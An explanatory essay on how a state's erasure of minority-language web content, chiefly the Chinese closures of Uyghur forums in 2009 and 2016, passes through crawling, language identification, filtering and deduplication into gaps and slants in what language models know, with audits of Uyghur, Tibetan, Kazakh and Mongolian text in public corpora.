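# How state erasure of minorities from the web shapes what language models know

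## How text on the web becomes what a language model knows

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, called a pretraining corpus, and then tune it to answer users. The model learns grammar, style and most of its facts from the pretraining corpus. Most of the text in this corpus comes from the public web, so a government that changes what is on the web can affect models it has no authority over.

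Erasure means removing text by or about a group from the public web, or keeping it off, through deletion, blocking, review before publication or intimidation of authors. If a minority has only a few websites, in a language that few outsiders write, a state can erase much of the existing text. The documented cases come mostly from China, and many concern political censorship in general rather than minorities.

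Whether an erasure changes what a model knows depends on the steps that turn web pages into a model's knowledge. Researchers have described these steps in detail, but nearly always for ordinary text and facts, without considering censorship. Applying their results to erasure therefore requires inference, though most of the inferences are straightforward.

### From page to corpus

Suppose a schoolteacher writes a web page, in a minority's language, about the year her town's schools stopped teaching in that language and parents kept their children home in protest.

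Before a language model can learn from a web page, a crawler, a program that fetches pages by following links, has to find it. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of periodic web snapshots. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026). Common Crawl is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it, as the Mozilla Foundation (2024) pointed out. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, three Common Crawl engineers, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), explain that each month's list of pages to fetch is drawn from previous records, ranked by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely a site is linked to the rest of the web. A teacher's page that hardly anyone links to ranks low, and no later step can recover it if the crawler never fetches it.

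Software then strips away menus and layout and keeps the main text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that only 58% of Common Crawl's captures since 2019 yielded at least 500 characters, a cut-off they chose themselves and which differs between corpora. The choice of extraction tool also strongly affects which pages are kept. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common tools on the same pages and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, 61% survived with only one. On about a quarter of the larger sites, a single tool accounted for at least 60% of the surviving pages, so a website's template can determine whether its text is kept.

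Language identification software then decides which language each page is in, and so which part of a corpus it enters. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) documents this step for an open corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. If the classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language are either dropped or filed under another one. FineWeb2's classifier has 1,880 labels, compared with 176 for the one used to build CulturaX, another open multilingual corpus. The classifier also gives each guess a confidence score, and pages that score below a threshold are removed. Penedo and colleagues set the threshold for each language one standard deviation below the median score, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. For Swahili, a threshold of about 0.3 worked best, and it removed almost 65% of the pages.

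Classifiers also make the opposite error with small languages that are related to a large one. More than 90% of the text they assign to the small language can be in the large one. To fix this, Penedo and colleagues kept only pages that contained words typical of the small language or whose address pointed to it. In the resulting dataset, FineWeb2, more than half of the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia for 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script. Losing a handful of independent sites could remove most of the everyday prose from such a corpus, though it would hardly affect an English one.

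Quality filters use crude signs, such as repeated words, average word length, or the share of lines that end in punctuation. FineWeb2 also requires every page to contain at least two very common words of its language. A list of names or a poem may fail such tests regardless of its worth. Many developers add toxicity filters, which can remove harmless mentions of marginalized groups. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), annotators would have kept 88.5% of the English sentences that such filters flagged.

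Deduplication, finally, reduces near-identical pages to one. (FineWeb2 does this before the quality filters; most pipelines leave it until last.) The usual method, MinHash, compares short fingerprints of pages. With FineWeb2's settings, two pages that have a fraction $s$ of their five-word sequences in common fall into the same cluster with probability

$$1-(1-s^{8})^{14},$$

which is about 92% when they share four fifths of those sequences and about 5% when they share half. One page per cluster stays. Penedo and colleagues did not discard the information about copies, however. They recorded how many pages each cluster had held and then repeated some survivors up to ten times, with the most repetitions for the cluster sizes that had fared best in the quality filters. In French, pages without any copy got no extra repetitions, and neither did the most heavily copied ones. If a few other sites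 had reposted the teacher's essay, it might enter training several times over. Alone, it would probably enter once.

During training, the model predicts each next word, or piece of a word, in a batch of text. An algorithm then shifts the model's parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it) slightly towards values that would have predicted that batch better. Training doesn't store the pages themselves, so the essay can get through every earlier step and still have almost no effect on the model.

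### Gap, slant and refusal

If a user asks the finished model why parents in that town kept their children home from school, the answer can go wrong in three ways, each with a different cause.

A gap is something a model does not know because its training text contains little or nothing about it. The model may answer that it does not know, or it may just as easily produce a plausible invention, such as a flu outbreak or a teachers' strike. A slant is a systematic lean in how a model describes something it does know about. A model with a slant will mention the boycott but present it as a misunderstanding over a reform that widened the children's opportunities, because most of the pages it learned from present it that way. A refusal occurs when a model declines to answer, either by suggesting another topic or by replying that it cannot discuss the matter. Refusals generally come from the later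 tuning or from a filter on the finished answers, so the parameters may still hold the teacher's whole story.

Users often cannot tell from a single reply whether a model lacks information or is refusing to give it. "I have no information about that" could mean either. Asking in different words or another language may bring out knowledge that a refusal hides, but not information that was never in the training corpus.

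### Why the number of documents matters

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), was an early study of how much text a model needs before it knows a fact. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

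Human annotators with the source text in front of them did best on the rare questions, which is evidence against the idea that rare facts are simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also ran something close to an experiment in erasure. They trained a smaller model on C4, an English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, then deleted all the documents they had matched to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained again. Accuracy fell steeply on questions that had matched many documents. It barely changed on questions that had matched few, because the first model had already failed most of them. Most censors delete less thoroughly, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of partial deletion. It does suggest that erasing a well-documented event would make a model noticeably worse at answering questions about it, while a model may already do badly on an event covered by only a dozen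 pages.

The later work keeps the link between frequency and recall and adds the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from broad fields to niches with fewer than 50 publications, and scored how accurate the references were on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores followed

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma),$$

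where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ the number of scholarly works on the topic, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models, and 74 to 94% within single model families.

Smith and colleagues explain the formula by comparing a signal with noise. A model has to represent far more facts than it has independent dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere. Each further mention of a fact strengthens its signal. More parameters provide more dimensions, and the interference shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. The model recalls a fact when its signal stands out above the interference. Smith and colleagues offer this as a motivation for the formula, not a proof. Their $S$ counts publications in a catalogue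 as a stand-in for training documents.

Along the middle stretch of the curve, recall depends on the logarithm of the number of documents, so a fall from 1,000 documents to 100 lowers it about as much as a fall from 100 to 10. In a straight-line fit, a tenfold larger literature raised the score by about 0.08 on average, while a tenfold larger model of the Llama family raised it by about 0.22. Larger models should therefore recall some facts that smaller models miss after a partial erasure, but they cannot recall a fact whose last mention is gone unless other text implies it.

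Text in one language can help a model slightly in recalling facts that are rare in another. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked 1,197 facts in 12 languages, including Chinese and Russian, through the training of one open model. Across all languages, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. The model still recalled some facts that were rare in a language, mostly because they were frequent in English. This transfer was limited and largely confined to certain relations between named things. It also seems to have favoured languages in the Latin script, so a minority that writes in another script would probably gain little from it.

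*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the name in a question often changed the result. One model gave the right occupation for the musician David Guetta but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Accuracy rose with the frequency of both the name used and the person or thing it referred to. If a town has an official name and another that its inhabitants use, a model might answer questions about its history correctly under only one of them, so a test that uses a single name could wrongly suggest that the model lacks that knowledge. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine when a model learns or forgets a fact, and that when the fact first appears in training may also matter.

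### When the deletion happens

A page that a censor deletes after a crawler has fetched it survives in older snapshots, but one deleted before any crawler reaches it never enters the corpus. The dates when Uyghur-language websites were deleted therefore matter as much as the number of sites that have disappeared.

The first half of the rule involves chance. If each crawl reaches a page with probability $c$, then $k$ crawls in a row miss it with probability $(1-c)^k$. Paris and colleagues estimated $c$ at about 0.51 for an archive of German academic pages, harvested twice a year, excluding a small core that every harvest captures. A page online for two of those harvests would be missed by both about 24% of the time. Their estimate for Common Crawl was about 0.78, but that figure is for whole domains, and a crawl that reaches a site may not fetch all its pages. They also found that sites outside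 the stable core differ among themselves, so an average probably overstates the chance that a crawl reaches the obscure ones.

An essay that disappeared from the web in 2017 can still train a model today if an old snapshot captured it, because FineWeb2 draws on 96 snapshots from 2013 to April 2024. But nobody can repost the essay from its original address, new links to it no longer raise its site's ranking, and the teacher who wrote it cannot add what happened the following year. FineWeb2 pools all snapshots before looking for duplicates, so repeated captures of a page should count as copies, but a deleted page gets no new captures. A developer who uses only recent snapshots will miss the essay.

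A page's absence from a recent snapshot is, by itself, weak evidence that the page was deleted, because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). An essay unchanged since 2015 may still be online but missing from this month's crawl. If a page is blocked rather than deleted, a crawler outside the country can still fetch it, but the people inside who would have copied it, linked to it or corrected it no longer see it.

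### Removing text and flooding the space

A state can also leave a page online and publish large amounts of other text on the same subject. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a state can shape training data. Censorship removes potentially critical content, and coordinated state media flood the data with the government's own. The paper's evidence concerns political news, but the same arithmetic applies to text about minorities. Suppose there are 100 pages about the school boycott, 10 of them critical of the authorities.

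| | Critical pages | All pages | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Censors remove 9 critical pages | 1 | 91 | 1.1% |
| Officials add 109 pages of their own | 10 | 209 | 4.8% |
| Both | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |

Removal reduces the number of documents that state a fact, and the evidence about frequency suggests that this makes a gap in the model's knowledge more likely. Flooding leaves all ten documents in place, so a model may still learn from them what the parents were protesting against. But text with the official framing now outnumbers them by a wider margin, which makes a slant more likely than a gap. When a state does both, the one remaining critical page has little chance of influencing either the facts a model learns or the tone it uses.

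Deduplication weakens the simplest kind of flooding because it reduces a hundred identical articles to one, and FineWeb2 does not add back copies of the most heavily copied texts. But by the formula above, articles that share only half of their five-word sequences nearly always count as separate documents, so official text that is rewritten or quoted inside longer pages keeps most of its weight.

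Models may not be able to sort true accounts from false ones by themselves. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested very small models on a corpus in which every problem occurred twice, once with the right answer and once with a random error. The largest model, with 86 million parameters, preferred the right answer 59% of the time, and those with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance. The proposed explanation for the preference is that random errors are hard to predict and so hard to learn. A self-consistent false account would not have this disadvantage, and an official version that many outlets repeat is usually consistent.

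The total also grows without state action. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026, about 24% of the pages with enough text to analyse contained text that AI had written or edited. The figure was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. Some of this AI text repeats what earlier models had learned, so a gap or slant in one generation of models can carry over into the training data of the next.

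## The deletion of the Uyghur-language web

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is Xinjiang, in the far northwest of China. They speak a Turkic language and usually write it in Arabic script. The Chinese authorities closed their main websites in 2009 and again from 2016 on. A crawler collecting Uyghur text today finds neither the big forums of the 2000s nor the ones that replaced them.

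The fullest account of the first closure is the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Trapped in a Virtual Cage* (2014), by Henryk Szadziewski and Greg Fay. The project campaigns on behalf of Uyghurs and found its anonymous interviewees through its own contacts. The report's numbers are more reliable than its interviews, because many come from counters on old home pages in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, or from China's internet registry.

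### What Uyghurs wrote before July 2009

The first Uyghur website, Makanim, opened in 1998. It used Latin letters because there was no software yet for Uyghur's Arabic script. Police closed it in 2002, after people began discussing independence on its bulletin board, but hundreds of other sites opened in the following years. Diyarim, one of the most popular, started around 2004 as an entertainment site. Its founder, Dilshat Perhat, sold banner advertisements and later added chat rooms and a forum.

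Dilnur Reyhan, a scholar of the Uyghur internet, found 843 Uyghur sites in a survey that ran from October 2009 to late 2010. Of these, 680 had servers in Xinjiang and 146 were abroad. She began three months after the authorities had cut Xinjiang off from the internet, so she may have missed sites that had already vanished. She then studied 151 of the Xinjiang sites more closely, choosing well-connected ones with frequent updates. About 82% of them used Uyghur in Arabic script. Roughly a quarter mixed news, entertainment and forums. The next largest categories were education, with 12%, and literature, with 11%. The literature was mainly PDF copies of classical, religious and historical books, plus poems by young bloggers. Reyhan found 44 political sites abroad and none in China.

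Forum users could not criticise Chinese policy directly, but Uyghurs in the United States could describe bilingual schooling there and compare it with schooling at home. People reposted articles from Radio Free Asia, a US government broadcaster, after replacing "Hitay", the Uyghur word for China, with the Mandarin "Zhongguo". In 2007 a party official in Yengisar county forced farmers to plant beans that they then could not sell. The farmers filmed their protest, and people discussed it online.

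Much of the rest was about ordinary life. Readers wrote to well-known authors, who sometimes answered. Some complained that a new film made Uyghurs look bad, and people on Diyarim collected money for an orphans' school and for a girl's hospital treatment. The Beijing professor Ilham Tohti founded Uighurbiz in 2006. The site was in Chinese because he wanted Uyghurs and Han Chinese, the country's majority, to understand each other better. All of these sites operated under rules about what people could post. A notice on Diyarim's forum banned anything that violated Chinese law or promoted separatism, and Perhat had signed an agreement with the authorities to keep such posts out.

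In the last snapshots before July 2009, the home pages of Diyarim, Salkin and Xabnam showed a combined total of 226,087 registered users, 145,608 threads and about 2.36 million posts. Anyone registered on all three sites was counted three times, so there were fewer people than registered users.

### Ten months without the internet

On July 5, 2009, a Uyghur demonstration in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, ended in violence that killed 197 people, by the official count. Around midnight, internet providers across the region began cutting service. The authorities restored it in steps, starting with two state news sites on December 28 and ending on May 14, 2010, with what they called full access.

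The Communist Party secretary of Urumqi said the internet shutdown was meant to "quench the riot quickly and prevent violence from spreading to other places", according to *Internet Available in Xinjiang, But Controls Over Information Remain* (2010) by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights there. Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang 'Still Offline'* reports that officials also blamed terrorists, separatists and religious extremists for spreading rumours and hatred online and by phone. The region's legislature then made it a crime to discuss separatism on the internet.

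The official explanation had some basis, since a few Uyghur sites had carried calls to demonstrate on July 5. But the Congressional-Executive Commission on China thought the internet's role in the rioting, as opposed to the demonstration, was unclear. Chinese media had blamed "hostile external forces". In *Invitation to a mourning ceremony*, Harris (2011) translated material from Uyghur sites that were operating legally just before the cut. Harris argues that the state was worried more broadly about a medium through which Uyghurs could form a community and mobilise.

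The closures also lasted longer than one would expect of an emergency measure. In October 2009 the site Gazina had lost its news section but still offered music and films. The whole site later disappeared.

Cutting the connection and closing the sites were separate acts. According to a resident's account summarised by Global Voices, ordinary users in Xinjiang could still open websites hosted in the region and some government sites elsewhere. So if Diyarim's server was local, its readers could still have reached it after the shutdown alone.

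### How many sites were lost

In October 2009, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders tried to open about 100 Uyghur sites and noted what went wrong at each, such as an error message or a very long delay. More than 85% were blocked, censored or otherwise unreachable, according to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. The Southern Mongolian Human Rights Information Center reported that an earlier check by Reporters Without Borders had found 54 of 65 sites blocked.

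These figures combine sites that no longer existed with sites that were only blocked. They also date from the middle of the shutdown, when some sites might still return, as Ulinix, a portal that belonged to Xinjiang University, later did. The Uyghur Human Rights Project later checked eleven sites inside China that Reporters Without Borders had listed. Of these, only Ulinix and a film site were working in May 2014. Two others had come back in 2012 and gone down again a year later.

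The Congressional-Executive Commission on China ran a much smaller check in July 2010, two months after the supposed full restoration, when its staff in Washington tried to open Diyarim, Salkin, Xabnam and Orkhun. The first three did not load, and Orkhun showed only a home page. From abroad, a blocked site could look like one that had been shut down, but residents of Urumqi had told Radio Free Asia in May that the same four sites were shut.

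The most commonly repeated figure is that over 80% of Uyghur sites never returned. Wired's *The Strange Death of the Uyghur Internet* (2022) credits it to the Uyghur Human Rights Project, which got it from Reyhan. It is an expert's estimate, not a site-by-site count. If it holds for the 680 sites she found in Xinjiang, more than 544 of them never came back.

China's internet registry listed 8,317 websites in Xinjiang in its July 2009 report and 3,721 in its next report, in January 2010, a drop of 55%. The number of sites in China as a whole grew by about 6% over the same period, so a nationwide slump did not cause the drop. The Xinjiang figures include sites that belonged to Han Chinese and to the government, so the Uyghur share cannot be calculated from them.

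### The people who ran the sites

In July 2010 a court in Xinjiang sentenced Perhat of Diyarim to five years in prison, Nureli Obul of Salkin to three and Nijat Azat of Xabnam to ten, all for endangering state security. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China reported that their cases also involved posts about hardship in the region. Gulmire Imin, who wrote for Salkin, received a life sentence for separatism, leaking state secrets and organising an illegal demonstration. In 2012 the United Nations Working Group on Arbitrary Detention called her imprisonment arbitrary because the government had not shown what threat she posed. A spokesman for an exile organisation claimed that at least 300 forum moderators were in detention, but there is little evidence for that number.

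Owners in prison can't restore a backup or renew a domain name, so the arrests helped make the closures permanent. The arrests also affected what other people dared to write. Young Uyghurs told the Uyghur Human Rights Project that parents and teachers had warned them not to post anything. The Yengisar farmers had suffered no consequences for their video in 2007, but in March 2014 the authorities detained three farmers near Kashgar who had complained online that officials had taken their land.

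### A partial recovery

New forums appeared after 2010, and some became large. They can be compared with the forums that had disappeared by using the counters on their home pages.

| Forum | Date of count | Registered users | Threads | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diyarim | May 2009 | 57,586 | 25,033 | 326,113 |
| Salkin | June 2009 | 70,624 | 54,013 | 1,008,209 |
| Xabnam | June 2009 | 97,877 | 66,562 | 1,025,108 |
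| **Together** | | **226,087** | **145,608** | **2,359,430** |
| Alkuyi | February 2014 | 96,369 | 6,625 | 132,722 |
| Bagdax | February 2014 | 25,949 | 9,304 | 181,906 |
| Misranim | February 2014 | 130,947 | 54,658 | 1,510,187 |
| **Together** | | **253,265** | **70,587** | **1,824,815** |

All three later forums had existed before 2009 but were far smaller then. By 2014 they had more registered users than the old forums, three quarters as many posts and about half as many threads. Misranim alone held 83% of the posts, which left the Uyghur web dependent on very few people. The number of sites also seems to have recovered. Enver Uyghur, an expert, told *Foreign Policy* in 2014 that there were 2,000, although he and Reyhan may have counted differently.

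The conversation had become more cautious. Comments saying that the 2007 film insulted Uyghurs stayed online. When a television serial drew the same complaint in 2012, somebody, probably the webmasters, removed the criticism. This example comes from a single interviewee, but it illustrates how sanitized content (text that remains after censorship, including self-censorship) can accumulate on a busy site, a change that a count of posts would not reveal.

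Uighurbiz reopened on servers abroad. Tohti could publish more freely there, but most readers in China could no longer reach the site. Police detained him in January 2014, and cyberattacks then took the site offline.

### The second collapse

In January 2016 the regional internet office said it had closed two Uyghur websites whose content "harmed ethnic unity", according to Radio Free Asia's *China Shutters Uyghur Websites For 'Harming Ethnic Unity'* (2016). That spring police detained at least five people who ran or wrote for Uyghur sites, according to Radio Free Asia's *Authorities Detain Uyghur Web Masters And Writers in China’s Xinjiang*. One was Tursunjan Memet, a 25-year-old administrator of Misranim, whose arrest notice accused him of inciting ethnic hatred and separatism and of publishing illegal writings on the site. Another was Omerjan Hesen, a local forestry official who wrote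 for Misranim. The Communist Party expelled him for attacking its ethnic and religious policies and distorting the history of Xinjiang.

Police released Misranim's founder, Ababekri Muhtar, in June, but Bagdax's founder, Ekpar Asat, did not reappear. The authorities had detained Asat once before, after July 2009, and he had restarted his site when they released him. Temple-Raston (2025), in *The disappearance of Ekpar Asat*, describes how Beijing erased his network and then made him disappear.

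Wired treats this later erasure as the latest in a series of blows that began in 2009. Its extent is less well documented than that of the first blow. Uyghur Times' *Xinjiang Internet Information Office continues to crack down on Uyghur online activities* names Bagdax and Misranim among seven major sites that the government has shut since 2009, but it does not date the closures. There are better figures on what happened to Uyghur writers and other intellectuals. *Detained and Disappeared* (Szadziewski, 2019) reports that by March 2019 the Uyghur Human Rights Project knew of 386 intellectuals whom the authorities had interned or imprisoned, or who had disappeared, including 285 scholars, artists and journalists.

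Some Uyghurs had already moved their conversations from the web to phones. The government built 3G networks in Xinjiang in 2011, and cheap smartphones followed, according to Religion News Service's *How technology opened new opportunities for Uighurs then became a trap* (2019). Many Uyghurs began using the messaging app WeChat, whose private chats web crawlers cannot read. This change would have reduced activity on the forums even without arrests. The state also policed phones. By 2018 Uyghurs knew that the police could detain them for failing to produce one, and in December 2023 the regional internet office ordered several public WeChat accounts to stop publishing news without a permit.

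### What kind of text disappeared

No Uyghur-language site inside China had been devoted to politics, so the closures mostly removed writing on other subjects. Forum threads contain questions, jokes, quarrels and the spellings people actually use. The people who wrote the lost threads included football fans, poets, parents with opinions about schools and people asking what a song meant. The sites that survived or returned after 2009 were mainly a university portal, a film site and non-political blogs. A model trained on them might learn to write correct Uyghur but learn little about what Uyghurs had been arguing over.

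The two collapses probably affected training data differently because of their dates. FineWeb2 draws on snapshots from 2013 onwards, so it cannot contain the posts on Diyarim, Salkin and Xabnam unless somebody copied them elsewhere. Misranim's 1.5 million posts were online during the early snapshots, so a crawler could have fetched some of them. The Wayback Machine goes back further, but a saved home page that shows a count of a million posts does not contain the posts themselves. Powers (2025) reports in *Saving the Uyghur internet* that one programmer is now trying to bring the Uyghur web back.

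The resulting gaps affected people before they affected any language model. One young Uyghur, whose grandfather had served in the army of the East Turkestan Republic, a short-lived state that preceded Communist rule, searched for pictures of that period and found none. Another told the Uyghur Human Rights Project that he had believed the state media's slanted account, which claimed that exiles had masterminded the violence of July 2009.

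### The Chinese-language web is shrinking too

Text in Chinese has also been disappearing, and most of it has nothing to do with minorities. *As China's Internet Disappears, 'We Lose Parts of Our Collective Memory'* (Yuan, 2024) cites official figures showing that the number of websites in China fell from 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023. That is a drop of 26%, though Yuan calls it more than a third. The share of the world's websites that use Chinese fell further, from 4.3% in 2013 to 1.3%, though a share can also fall because other languages grow.

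In a widely read post, the blogger He Jiayan estimated that more than 99% of older Chinese web material had been lost. He had searched Baidu, China's main search engine, for pages from 1998 to 2005 about Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and got a single result, which was actually from 2021. Yuan ran similar searches for other well-known people and also found almost nothing. But these searches measure only what Baidu is willing or able to show. Yuan noticed that more articles about the 2008 Sichuan earthquake turned up for people who already knew the journalists' names, so some pages that other searches missed still existed.

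Researchers at Peking University once ran an archive meant to keep 2.5 billion Chinese web pages permanently. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers say internet archives are fast disappearing* (2024) reported that it would not load from Taiwan or Europe in May 2024. The archive may still exist on a machine in Beijing, but developers elsewhere can't get old Chinese text from it for now.

Politics is only one of the causes. Storing old pages costs money and earns little, and many writers and readers have moved to mobile apps. A Taiwanese academic told Radio Free Asia that websites in Taiwan disappear too, mostly for commercial reasons. The Society for Threatened Peoples' *China is the world's biggest enemy of internet freedom* cites Chinese state media as saying that the authorities banned about 13,000 websites from 2015 on. That is about 1% of the 1.4 million drop in the total number of sites,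 though the periods don't match exactly.

Formal bans are a poor measure of political pressure. A company that fears the censors has another reason not to pay for an archive, and individuals hide old posts that nationalists might dig up. When a company has both commercial and political motives, outsiders cannot tell which was decisive.

The Uyghur closures of 2009 are easier to explain than later ones because sites vanished in Xinjiang while the rest of the Chinese web was still growing. After 2016 the wider Chinese web was shrinking too, and some small Uyghur sites may have closed because their readers had moved to WeChat or their owners had run out of money. Misranim's case is different because the police named the site in an arrest notice.

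## What training data holds in Uyghur, Tibetan, Kazakh and Mongolian

Developers who want Uyghur text today can use only what stayed online after the closures or what earlier crawls saved. Researchers have measured the public corpora and found little text in Uyghur, Tibetan, Kazakh or Mongolian. Deletion explains part of the Uyghur shortage. The most alarming figure for Kazakh and Mongolian, a count of zero, results largely from the software that sorts pages by language.

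China's 2020 census counted about 11.8 million Uyghurs, 7.1 million Tibetans, 6.3 million Mongols and 1.6 million Kazakhs. These figures are by ethnicity, and some members of each group, especially among the Mongols, speak mainly Chinese.

### An audit from Peking University

The most detailed study of these languages, *MC²* (2023, revised 2024), is already a few years old. In it, Zhang, Tao and colleagues audited the open multilingual corpora of the time and then built a larger one, also called MC². The corpora CC100, OSCAR and CulturaX all draw on Common Crawl.

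| | CC100 | OSCAR | CulturaX | MC², new crawl only | MC², complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | none | 532 MB | 718 MB | 1.7 GB | 2.2 GB |
| Uyghur | 378 MB | 146 MB (labelled: 220 MB) | 338 MB (labelled: 403 MB) | 520 MB | 736 MB |
| Kazakh, Arabic script | none | none | none | 937 MB | 937 MB |
| Mongolian, traditional script | none | none | none | 970 MB | 970 MB |

Two of the Uyghur figures needed correcting because much of the text labelled as Uyghur was in another language. CulturaX keeps the address of every page, so the team sorted its Uyghur section by website and checked all 654 sites by hand. About 16% of the data was in Kazakh or Arabic, compared with 33% in OSCAR. The paper's introduction gives up to 34% for CulturaX, but this looks like a mistake, since the sizes in the table work out at 16% for CulturaX and 34% for OSCAR.

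The third-largest site in CulturaX's Uyghur section, with 9% of the documents, was the Kazakh edition of People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper. Kazakhs in China write in an Arabic script that resembles the Uyghur one, and the classifier misclassified their language as Uyghur. CulturaX therefore contained about 65 MB of mislabeled Kazakh in Arabic script. A model trained on that section would learn Kazakh words as if they were Uyghur.

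To avoid such errors, Zhang and colleagues listed good websites for each language instead of relying on a classifier. They found the sites through search engines, web portals, social media and links between sites, then crawled every page they could reach from each home page. They had an AI coding assistant write a separate text extractor for each site. This dealt with another fault of the older corpora, which was leftover headers and footers. Zhang and colleagues found these in 42 of the 100 Tibetan pages they sampled from CulturaX.

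The Uyghur crawl yielded 1.1 GB, but only 520 MB remained after deduplication and filtering. Some of the removed text was already in CulturaX, and some was duplicated because minority-language sites often repost each other's articles.

### Mostly news

Most of MC² is news. The rest comes from cultural sites, government sites, Wikipedia and a mixed category. The corpus excludes books for copyright reasons. Zhang and colleagues consider news articles well suited to a model that has little text to learn from, because they are usually grammatical. They also warn that the articles could carry the biases of the media that published them.

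For Uyghur, this mix is close to the reverse of what the web offered before July 2009. A model trained on it would probably get the names of officials right but describe life in Xinjiang much as a licensed newspaper does, so its answers are likely to be slanted as well as incomplete.

A smaller finding, on the use of Chinese characters, also suggests formal prose. The characters appear in 9.3% of the Uyghur documents in MC², compared with 2.5% of the Tibetan ones and under 1% of the Kazakh and Mongolian ones. In a sample of 50 Uyghur documents containing Chinese characters, 86% used them to add a translation after a name or technical term, as an official text or a textbook might. Only 14% switched languages mid-sentence.

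### Counts in newer corpora

Newer corpora hold more Uyghur text than MC², but apparently not more Tibetan. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes HPLT v2, which combines Common Crawl with crawls by the Internet Archive from 2012 to 2020. It holds 442,400 Uyghur documents with 1.75 billion characters, or about 3.3 GB, which is eight times the amount labelled as Uyghur in CulturaX. Its Tibetan part has 27,440 documents and takes up about 0.8 GB, hardly more than in CulturaX and well under half of the 2.2 GB in MC².

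HPLT v2 contains one Uyghur document for every 2,800 in Simplified Chinese, and one Tibetan document for every 45,000. By comparison, one in 120 people in China is Uyghur and one in 200 is Tibetan.

HPLT v2 includes Kazakh and Mongolian only in Cyrillic, with 2.6 million documents in Kazakh and 2.1 million in Mongolian. Penedo and colleagues report similar amounts of Cyrillic text in FineWeb2, with 3.3 million documents in Kazakh and 1.6 million in Mongolian. Since HPLT v2 has no category for Kazakh in Arabic script, some of the text it labels Uyghur may again be Kazakh.

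HPLT 3.0, the successor to HPLT v2, is far larger, with about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had fluent speakers inspect samples in 23 languages for *HPLT 3.0* and found that roughly 70% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. None of the 23 languages was Uyghur, Tibetan, Kazakh or Mongolian, so the error rate for these four could be low or very high.

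Machine translation has produced more Uyghur and Tibetan text than any of these crawls. In *CUTE*, Zhuang and Sun (2025) present what they call the largest open corpus in the two languages. It has two 25 GB sets, each containing Chinese, Uyghur, Tibetan and English. Before building it, they had people assess translations between Chinese and the two minority languages, who found them close in quality to translations between Chinese and English.

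Measuring datasets in gigabytes overstates how much Uyghur and Tibetan they hold relative to Chinese and English. *Enhancing Cross-Lingual Transfer through Reversible Transliteration* (2025) lists training data taken mainly from the parallel set in *CUTE*, which has the same passages in every language. About 934,000 passages take up 2.5 GB in Chinese, 3.6 GB in English, 7.4 GB in Uyghur and 11.2 GB in Tibetan. Computers store a Tibetan letter in three bytes and an English one in one, and the translations may also be wordier. At these rates, the 2.2 GB of Tibetan in MC² contain about as much information as 0.7 GB of English.

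Translated text can teach a model Uyghur grammar and vocabulary, but its claims about Uyghurs come from the originals, which were probably in Chinese or English. A model trained on ten times as much translated as authentic Uyghur could become fluent in the language but learn little of what Uyghurs themselves wrote.

### The same languages across the border

Kazakh and Mongolian seem to offer a natural experiment because people write each language under different governments and in different scripts on either side of China's border. The CulturaX dataset held 18 GB of Kazakh and 12 GB of Mongolian in Cyrillic, the script of Kazakhstan and Mongolia, but nothing labeled as either language in the scripts used in China.

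When Zhang and colleagues crawled Chinese sites directly, they found almost a gigabyte of text in each language. The text was online and readable, but the big corpora either lacked it or contained it under another label. The zeros in those corpora are therefore not the strong evidence of erasure that a real absence of text would be.

With these amounts in place of the zeros, the gap in text per person is much larger for Mongolian than for Kazakh. Kazakhstan has about 14 million ethnic Kazakhs, nine times as many as China, and 19 times as much Kazakh text. That is about 1,300 bytes per person in Kazakhstan and 600 in China, roughly a twofold difference. Mongolia has 3.5 million people to China's 6.3 million Mongols, but twelve times as much Mongolian text. That is 3,400 bytes per person in Mongolia and about 150 in China. The difference in letters is more than thirtyfold, because the traditional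 script needs three bytes per letter and Cyrillic needs two. Even if only half of China's Mongols can read the traditional script, a difference of more than fifteenfold would still need explaining.

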